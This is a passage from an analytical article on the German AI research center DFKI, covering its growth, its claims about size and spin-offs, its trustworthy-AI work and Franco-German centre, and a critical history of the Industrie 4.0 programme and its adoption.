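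DFKI now also has a fourth kind of location, the TransferLab, where it works with a partner for several years. Koehler announced the format in 2019 as a way to pursue fundamental advances with industry, and it has continued since her term ended. A planned TransferLab in Heilbronn will work on AI for the food business with money from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The foundation's founder built up the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and is a DFKI shareholder. Another TransferLab, with the Mainz research institute TRON, is for cancer research.

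### Growth before and after 2019

DFKI measures its size by its annual project volume.

| Year | Volume (€ million) | Staff and students |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1992 | about 10 | about 200 |
| 2017 | 45.9 | |
| 2018 | 48.8 | 620 + 460 = 1,080 |
| 2019 | 56.6 | |
| 2020 | 64.6 | |
| 2021 | 76.3 | |
| 2022 | 82.8 (estimate) | about 1,460 |
| 2026 | | 960 + 600 = 1,560 |

Wahlster said when he left that turnover had doubled every ten years. This roughly matches the table, in which turnover grew from €10 million to €48.8 million in 26 years, doubling about every eleven years. The €10 million figure is very rough, however.

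Growth was much faster after his tenure, with volume rising by 70 percent between 2018 and 2022. Growth has since slowed, and the 2025 output of €93.8 million was about 13 percent above the estimate for 2022.

Research grants usually run for several years, so projects that DFKI had won under Wahlster paid for much of the work in 2019. The whole field was also booming. At the handover, Wahlster pointed out that the federal government was about to strengthen the AI centers and that Germany would advertise 100 new AI professorships. His successors took over at a good time, and the company he left them was able to benefit from it. The difference should therefore not be attributed to the change of leader.

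From 2018 to 2022, staff numbers rose by about 35 percent, only half as fast as financial volume, so volume per head went up by a quarter. Higher wages and prices account for some of this increase, since the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Krüger complained of "rampant inflation" in late 2022. The number of projects more than doubled, from over 250 in 2019 to over 560 in 2026. Either the average project has become smaller or DFKI now counts projects differently.

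DFKI's best-known claim about its size is that it is the world's largest AI research center. When it described itself this way in 2019, it had more than 1,000 staff, including more than 400 graduate students. Elsewhere it has claimed to be the largest independent center. Testing the claim would require full-time equivalents for DFKI and its competitors, and a rule on which institutions count. "Independent" presumably excludes company laboratories and university departments, which make up most of the competition. It is also an odd description of a center whose owners include Google and Microsoft.

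DFKI also often cites the number of its former staff who are professors, which it put at more than 140 in 2019 and now puts at more than 160. Checking these totals would take a list of names, with each person's years at DFKI and date of appointment. Some cases are easy to confirm. In 2019 a jury for the Gesellschaft für Informatik chose ten formative figures of German AI, five of whom had worked at DFKI. Three of the five, Elisabeth André, Susanne Biundo-Stephan and Bernhard Nebel, left DFKI for professorships in Augsburg, Ulm and Freiburg. The other two, Wahlster and Siekmann, were professors before DFKI existed, so a careful count would leave them out.

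The spin-off figures are harder to check. A 2019 DFKI profile reports 88 companies and more than 2,500 jobs. DFKI held shares in only three companies that year, so its accounts are little help. Checking the figures would mean looking up each firm in the commercial register, finding out what it took from DFKI besides a founder, and counting the jobs that still exist. Even an accurate count could be a poor measure of DFKI's influence, because some of those founders would have started a company anyway.

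### Trustworthy AI and the center with Inria

Trustworthy AI is research into systems whose behavior people can understand, check and rely on. DFKI's work on it continues Wahlster's early interest in programs that explain themselves. Projects in the center's 2019 newsletter included XAI 4.0, on explaining AI decisions in factories, and SELFIE, on computer systems that check themselves for errors. An explanation helps a person judge a decision, while formal checking is meant to show that a system cannot break certain rules.

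DFKI later gathered such work in an initiative called CERTAIN. In 2024 it announced an agreement with the French institute SystemX to link CERTAIN with Confiance.ai, a French programme for trustworthy AI in industry (DFKI, 2024). In November, Winter (2026) reported in *German AI Centers Jointly Train Researchers in Responsible AI* that Germany's six AI competence centers, including DFKI, had also held a joint course for researchers on who is responsible for an AI system and how to apply the EU's AI Act.

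DFKI's main French partner is Inria, the national research institute for digital science. The two have run joint projects since 2020, and DFKI describes one on translating German and French sign language. They also hold a summer school, and the sixth, in 2026, was about trusted AI.

An agreement to set up a Franco-German center for AI was signed in Paris on 18 June 2026, with the research ministers of both countries present. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) sets out three main parts. A "Project Factory" will turn joint research into prototypes and give companies access to the projects. Exchange programmes will move researchers between the countries, and a think tank will advise on regulation, ethics and standards. Other universities and companies can join.

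The announcement promises a "permanent, institutionalized structure" but gives no budget, staff numbers or legal form. The budget matters most for DFKI, because it has relied on temporary grants since 1988 and a permanent center would need permanent funding.

Offices were due to open from July 2026, and the first programmes were due to start late in the year. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026) also reported that the partners would set up the center by the end of 2026. In early July, Saarland University's *KI-Land Saarland soll Europas Zukunft sichern* (2026) still described it as something the two institutes wanted to create. At the start of December, there was no public sign that a programme had begun, and DFKI's latest press releases were about other topics. The offices may have opened without an announcement, but for now the center consists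 of a signed agreement and a timetable.

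## Industrie 4.0, from the published proposals and later studies

Industrie 4.0 is a German programme for factories in which machines, workpieces and software exchange data and coordinate production. Its building block is the cyber-physical system, a physical device with a built-in computer and a network connection that let software monitor and control it. For example, a milling machine is a cyber-physical system if software elsewhere in the plant can check which tool it holds and start a job.

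The "4.0" stands for a fourth industrial revolution. Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2013), in *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0*, the programme's main report, use a diagram from DFKI to explain the count. The first revolution brought water and steam power in the late 18th century, the second brought electrically powered mass production around 1900, and the third brought electronics and computers around 1970. The diagram illustrates these with a mechanical loom of 1784, the production lines of the Cincinnati slaughterhouses of 1870, and an early programmable controller of 1969, but gives no example of the fourth. The slaughterhouse lines came about 30 years before the revolution they illustrate. Other people counted differently, and in May 2012 the EU's industry commissioner proclaimed a third industrial revolution.

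### A workpiece with its own record

Suppose a plant makes metal card cases, each engraved with a customer's name.

1. The order system creates a digital record for one case, with its dimensions, the name and the delivery date. A radio tag on the metal blank holds the record, or a number that leads to it.
2. The blank reaches a milling machine. The machine reads the tag, selects the tool, loads the right program and starts cutting. Nobody has to reset it by hand, so the next case can have a different shape.
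3. The machine adds its measurements to the record.
4. One of two engraving stations fails with four cases waiting. Engraving takes three minutes a case, and the other station already has two in line. If all four moved there, the last would be ready after 18 minutes. But a second milling machine can also engrave, at five minutes a case. The scheduling software compares the options and sends two cases to each machine, so that all of them are ready after 12 minutes.
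5. The finished case keeps its record, which helps with later repairs.

Most of this needs only tags, a network, ordinary software and an agreed data format, not AI. The format matters because "diameter" must mean the same thing in one manufacturer's machine as in another company's order system. Even the rescheduling is simple with four cases, since a program can try every split. With hundreds of orders and dozens of machines, there are far too many combinations to try, so the software needs the search and planning methods that AI shares with operations research. Machine learning is useful where nobody can write down the rules, for instance to find scratches in camera images or to predict from vibrations that a station is about to fail.

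Wahlster later described a similar order of events in DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), an interview with the center's own spokesman. He called AI the "second wave" of digital manufacturing, after a first wave that had put production data into digital form.

### From an article to a national platform

The programme began in the Forschungsunion, a council of business people and scientists that advised the federal government on research. Its group for communication technology included Wahlster, Henning Kagermann and Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post. According to Wahlster, the group chose to focus on manufacturing in September 2010 because half of German jobs depended on it directly or indirectly. In December he suggested the name "Industrie 4.0", since "cyber-physical production systems" was too unwieldy. The group proposed the project to the government on 25 January 2011.

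Kagermann, Wahlster and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the research ministry presented Industrie 4.0 to the public on 1 April 2011 in VDI nachrichten (2011), a weekly newspaper for engineers. They wanted Germany to be the leading supplier in the new market by 2020. Their main technical idea was that the unfinished product would take an active part in its own production. Each machine would get its processing instructions from the product, without a central controller. They mentioned AI only in DFKI's name, but they relied on semantic technologies, which describe data so that programs can interpret its meaning. This is a form of knowledge representation, which DFKI had worked on since 1989.

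Two days later Wahlster used the term in a speech at the opening of the Hannover Messe, Germany's main industrial fair, and by his account Chancellor Angela Merkel picked it up in hers. The article had described the project as already approved, but the government formally adopted it in November.

The three authors' posts suggest what each contributed. Kagermann had led the software company SAP until 2009. He was president of acatech, the national academy of engineering, and sat on the supervisory boards of companies such as BMW and Deutsche Post, so he could bring industry in. Lukas ran the ministry's department for key technologies and represented a likely source of research money. Wahlster had the research on products with digital memories. The article does not identify who wrote which part. In his Mainz lecture *Industrie 4.0*, Wahlster (2017) named the three as the fathers of the idea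 and did not include Helbig.

From then on, acatech did much of the organizing. In 2012 it coordinated a working group chaired by Kagermann and Siegfried Dais of Bosch. According to acatech's *Industrie 4.0*, the group presented its final recommendations to Merkel on 8 April 2013.

The English edition names Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig as authors, but the German original, *Deutschlands Zukunft als Produktionsstandort sichern* (2013), calls them *Herausgeber*, or editors. The English edition also lists a core writing team of thirteen, none of them from DFKI. They came from companies such as Siemens, Bosch and Trumpf, three industry associations, the metalworkers' union IG Metall, the technical university in Aachen and acatech. Two DFKI researchers, Dietmar Dengler and Alassane Ndiaye, are listed among the additional authors. Wahlster was spokesman for the subgroup on people and work, and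 the machine builder Manfred Wittenstein for the one on the smart factory.

The working group recommended a "dual strategy". German factories should adopt the technology, and German machine builders should sell it to the world. For this, companies had to connect their systems in three ways:

- within a factory, from the sensors up to the business software
- between companies, so that suppliers and customers could exchange data
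- over a product's life, from the first design to servicing

Common standards came first among the eight areas in which the group called for action.

On 9 April 2013, the industry associations Bitkom (digital), VDMA (machine building) and ZVEI (electrical manufacturing) founded Plattform Industrie 4.0 to continue the work. Companies ran its steering committee, and acatech coordinated its scientific advisers. The federal economics and research ministries joined the leadership in 2015, the year the platform published its *Implementation Strategy*.

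### The factory in Kaiserslautern

Wahlster said in 2021 that the proposal had built on "our world's first 'Smart Factory' at DFKI-Kaiserslautern", under development since 2005. The plant is in DFKI's building, but a separate nonprofit association of companies and research institutes, SmartFactory-KL, runs it. The main link between DFKI and the association was Detlef Zühlke, a professor of production automation at the University of Kaiserslautern. He initiated the association in 2005 and chaired it until 2019. He led DFKI's department for Innovative Factory Systems from 2009 to 2017, so the factory's first four years were more the work of Zühlke and the association than of DFKI.

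Zühlke's department worked on factories made of interchangeable modules. According to DFKI's *Newsletter 1_2011* (2011), it took a modular production unit to the same Hannover Messe at which Wahlster introduced the new term. The unit applied service-oriented architecture, an idea from business software, to machines. Each module's abilities, such as drilling a hole, are services that other software can call, so engineers can add or replace a module without rewriting the control program for the whole line.

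The other strand was SemProm, a project on digital product memories that Wahlster led from 2008 with funding from the research ministry. Using Zühlke's plant, the researchers gave every factory module and every blank a machine-readable record of its function and history, which Wahlster now calls a digital twin. The tag on the card case is such a record. The digital product memory is also the clearest technical link between DFKI and the programme, because the 2011 article names it as finished research on which Germany could build.

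In 2017 DFKI and SmartFactory-KL exhibited a later version of the plant in Hannover with 18 partner companies. They had added a module that connected sensors and motors to the control system and had some computing power of its own. Operating data traveled through MQTT, a simple messaging protocol, to two dashboards, and visitors could specify a product in a web-based configurator. DFKI reported that the plant's data had become much easier to access, but it did not report any measurements of output, downtime or the time needed to switch products. The exhibit was evidence that equipment from many manufacturers could work together, but it did not show whether the system would be profitable for a factory owner.

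The plant was also newer than anything most owners had. DFKI's *Hannover Messe 2018* (2018) addressed this problem with a demonstration of edge devices, small computers installed next to older machines to collect their data and send it to the cloud for analysis.

### Promises and results

The first version of the recommendations, *Deutschlands Zukunft als Produktionsstandort sichern* (2012), promised factories that would break down less often and combine the highest productivity with much more flexibility. Bitkom (2015) later popularized a forecast of €78 billion in additional value added by 2025 in six sectors, or 1.7 percent of extra growth a year. Value added in these sectors was forecast to grow from about €344 billion in 2013 to €422 billion in 2025, a rise of 23 percent over twelve years, so the 1.7 percent applies to them and not to the German economy as a whole. Fraunhofer, whose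 researchers made the forecast with Bitkom, conceded that there were only a few applications to study and that the effects of widespread use could only be roughly estimated.

Checking whether Industrie 4.0 added the expected €78 billion by 2025 would require knowing how the six sectors would have done without it. Surveys do show how many companies use the technology. The three associations asked companies about it in January 2013, and Bitkom (2025) and Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026) have more recent results.

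| Survey | Companies | Using Industrie 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 278, mainly machine builders | 12% |
| 2025 | 552 manufacturers with at least 100 staff | 71% |
| 2026 | 555 manufacturers with at least 100 staff | 97% |

The rise since 2013 is real, though the samples differ. The jump from 71 to 97 percent in one year is hard to believe and probably comes from a change in the questions or in the list of applications. The 2026 list includes 3D printing and virtual reality, so a company can count as a user without having connected any machines. Figures for more specific uses are lower, at 45 percent each for digital twins and platforms for connected devices, and 40 percent for AI in production.

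The 2026 survey was a representative telephone poll, according to Bitkom's *Mangelnde IT-Infrastruktur und Daten bremsen Einsatz digitaler Zwillinge* (2026). Half of the companies called themselves laggards. Only 10 percent considered Germany the leading country in Industrie 4.0, while 34 percent named China and 21 percent the United States. These are opinions. Bitkom's members sell digital technology, but that gives the association little reason to exaggerate Germany's weakness, except perhaps to ask for more support.

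Surveys of German manufacturers in 2015, 2018 and 2022 are better for tracking change because some companies took part more than once. Adoption grew by 12 percent between the first two surveys and by only 5 percent between the last two. A small group of companies made most of the progress, while most others made none and some stopped using technologies they had adopted.

Fjodorovs and Dieterle (2026), in *15 Jahre Industrie 4.0*, conclude that German industry is still far from the original vision. They compared published cases and surveys by others, several of them by consulting firms. One of these surveys put companies worldwide at 2.4 on a six-stage scale, where stage two means that systems are connected and stage three that managers can see what is happening in the plant. Europe scored slightly lower. Fjodorovs and Dieterle place a press shop in Halle, a joint venture of Porsche and the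 machine builder Schuler, at the top of the scale. It analyzes each batch of metal, adjusts the presses to prevent cracks, and schedules its own maintenance during breaks in production.

The evidence on productivity is more favorable but less specific. *Unleashing Productivity Growth in the Age of Digitalisation* (2026), a paper from the economic research institute ZEW, covers small and medium-sized German companies from 2016 to 2021. Less productive companies with more digital capital came closer to the leaders in their industry, and the link was stronger for those that were already well equipped. For a related analysis, described in ZEW's *Digital firms are more productive*, researchers calculated digital capital by adding up each company's spending on digital projects and allowing for its rapid loss of value, so a company that stops spending soon has little digital capital left.

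These results cover every kind of digitalization, including a new website or accounting system, and they include service companies as well as factories. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because productive companies have more money to spend on software. The studies make it plausible that Industrie 4.0 raises productivity, but they give no figure to compare with the €78 billion.

### Old automation and new standards

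A common criticism is that Industrie 4.0 was a new name for automation that already existed. The 2013 recommendations contain some good evidence for this. They state that computers already supported about 90 percent of industrial manufacturing processes. A footnote quotes Günter Spur, a German engineer who wrote in 1997 that electronic data processing would connect all parts of the factory. The first example of an application is a useful but modest change for something called an industrial revolution. It concerns a car body assembly line that uses 12 percent of its energy during breaks in production. Shutting down idle robots, fans and lasers would cut weekly consumption from 45,000 to about 40,000 kilowatt-hours.

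Fjodorovs and Dieterle describe Industrie 4.0 as a collective name for combining and developing technologies. In their view, this also helps to explain its slow adoption. Earlier industrial revolutions had a key technology that put companies under immediate pressure. People recognized them as revolutions afterward, whereas Industrie 4.0 started as a strategy.

Industrie 4.0 was also openly an industrial policy, meant to protect German manufacturing and increase exports. Schroeder, in *Germany's Industrie 4.0 Strategy*, describes a political response that at times bordered on euphoria and made the programme a central goal of economic policy. This political purpose gave ministries and associations a reason to promote results before there were many, though it doesn't make the technical work worthless.

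The best reply to the critics is that the programme produced standards that companies would have struggled to agree on alone. The main one is the asset administration shell, a standardized digital description of a machine or component. It has an identification number and separate sections for information such as technical data, documentation and maintenance. Each property refers to a shared definition, so a buyer's software can look up a motor's maximum speed and find it in the same form whichever company made the motor. Without such a standard, engineers have to write a translation for every pair of systems.

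Fjodorovs and Dieterle report that companies often still have to define and program interfaces for each project, despite the administration shell and OPC UA, an older standard for exchanging machine data. Many plants have machines of different ages from different manufacturers, and some of the data is still in Excel files. The administration shell is an achievement of the programme, but so far it has saved companies less work than its supporters hoped.

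### How much credit DFKI deserves

DFKI's part in the proposal is well documented. Its director, Wahlster, co-wrote the first article and co-edited the recommendations, and its research on product memories supplied one of the central ideas. The claim that Wahlster invented the name rests on his own account, which is credible because he placed Kagermann and Lukas at the meeting where he suggested it. But acatech, the ministry, the associations and companies such as Bosch and Siemens turned the proposal into a programme. Kagermann received the 2020 Honda Prize for the initiative. RICAIP, DFKI's partner in factory research, is roughly right to call the center "one of the German research organizations" behind the strategy.

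When asked in 2021 whether Germany had become the leading supplier by 2020, Wahlster said yes, and added that every smart factory in the world contained German components. He did not give the market shares needed to check the first claim. The second could be true of many countries, since a modern factory has parts from all over the world. He also cited more than 100,000 publications and 10,000 conferences, which are good evidence that the term spread, and DFKI can take a good deal of credit for that.

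Tracing an effect on the German economy to one institute is much harder. Researchers would have to follow a DFKI result into a product, find the factories that bought it and compare them with similar factories that did not. They could sensibly start with the institute's partner companies in SmartFactory-KL, which could report how long it took to switch a production line to a new product before and after they adopted SmartFactory-KL's modules.
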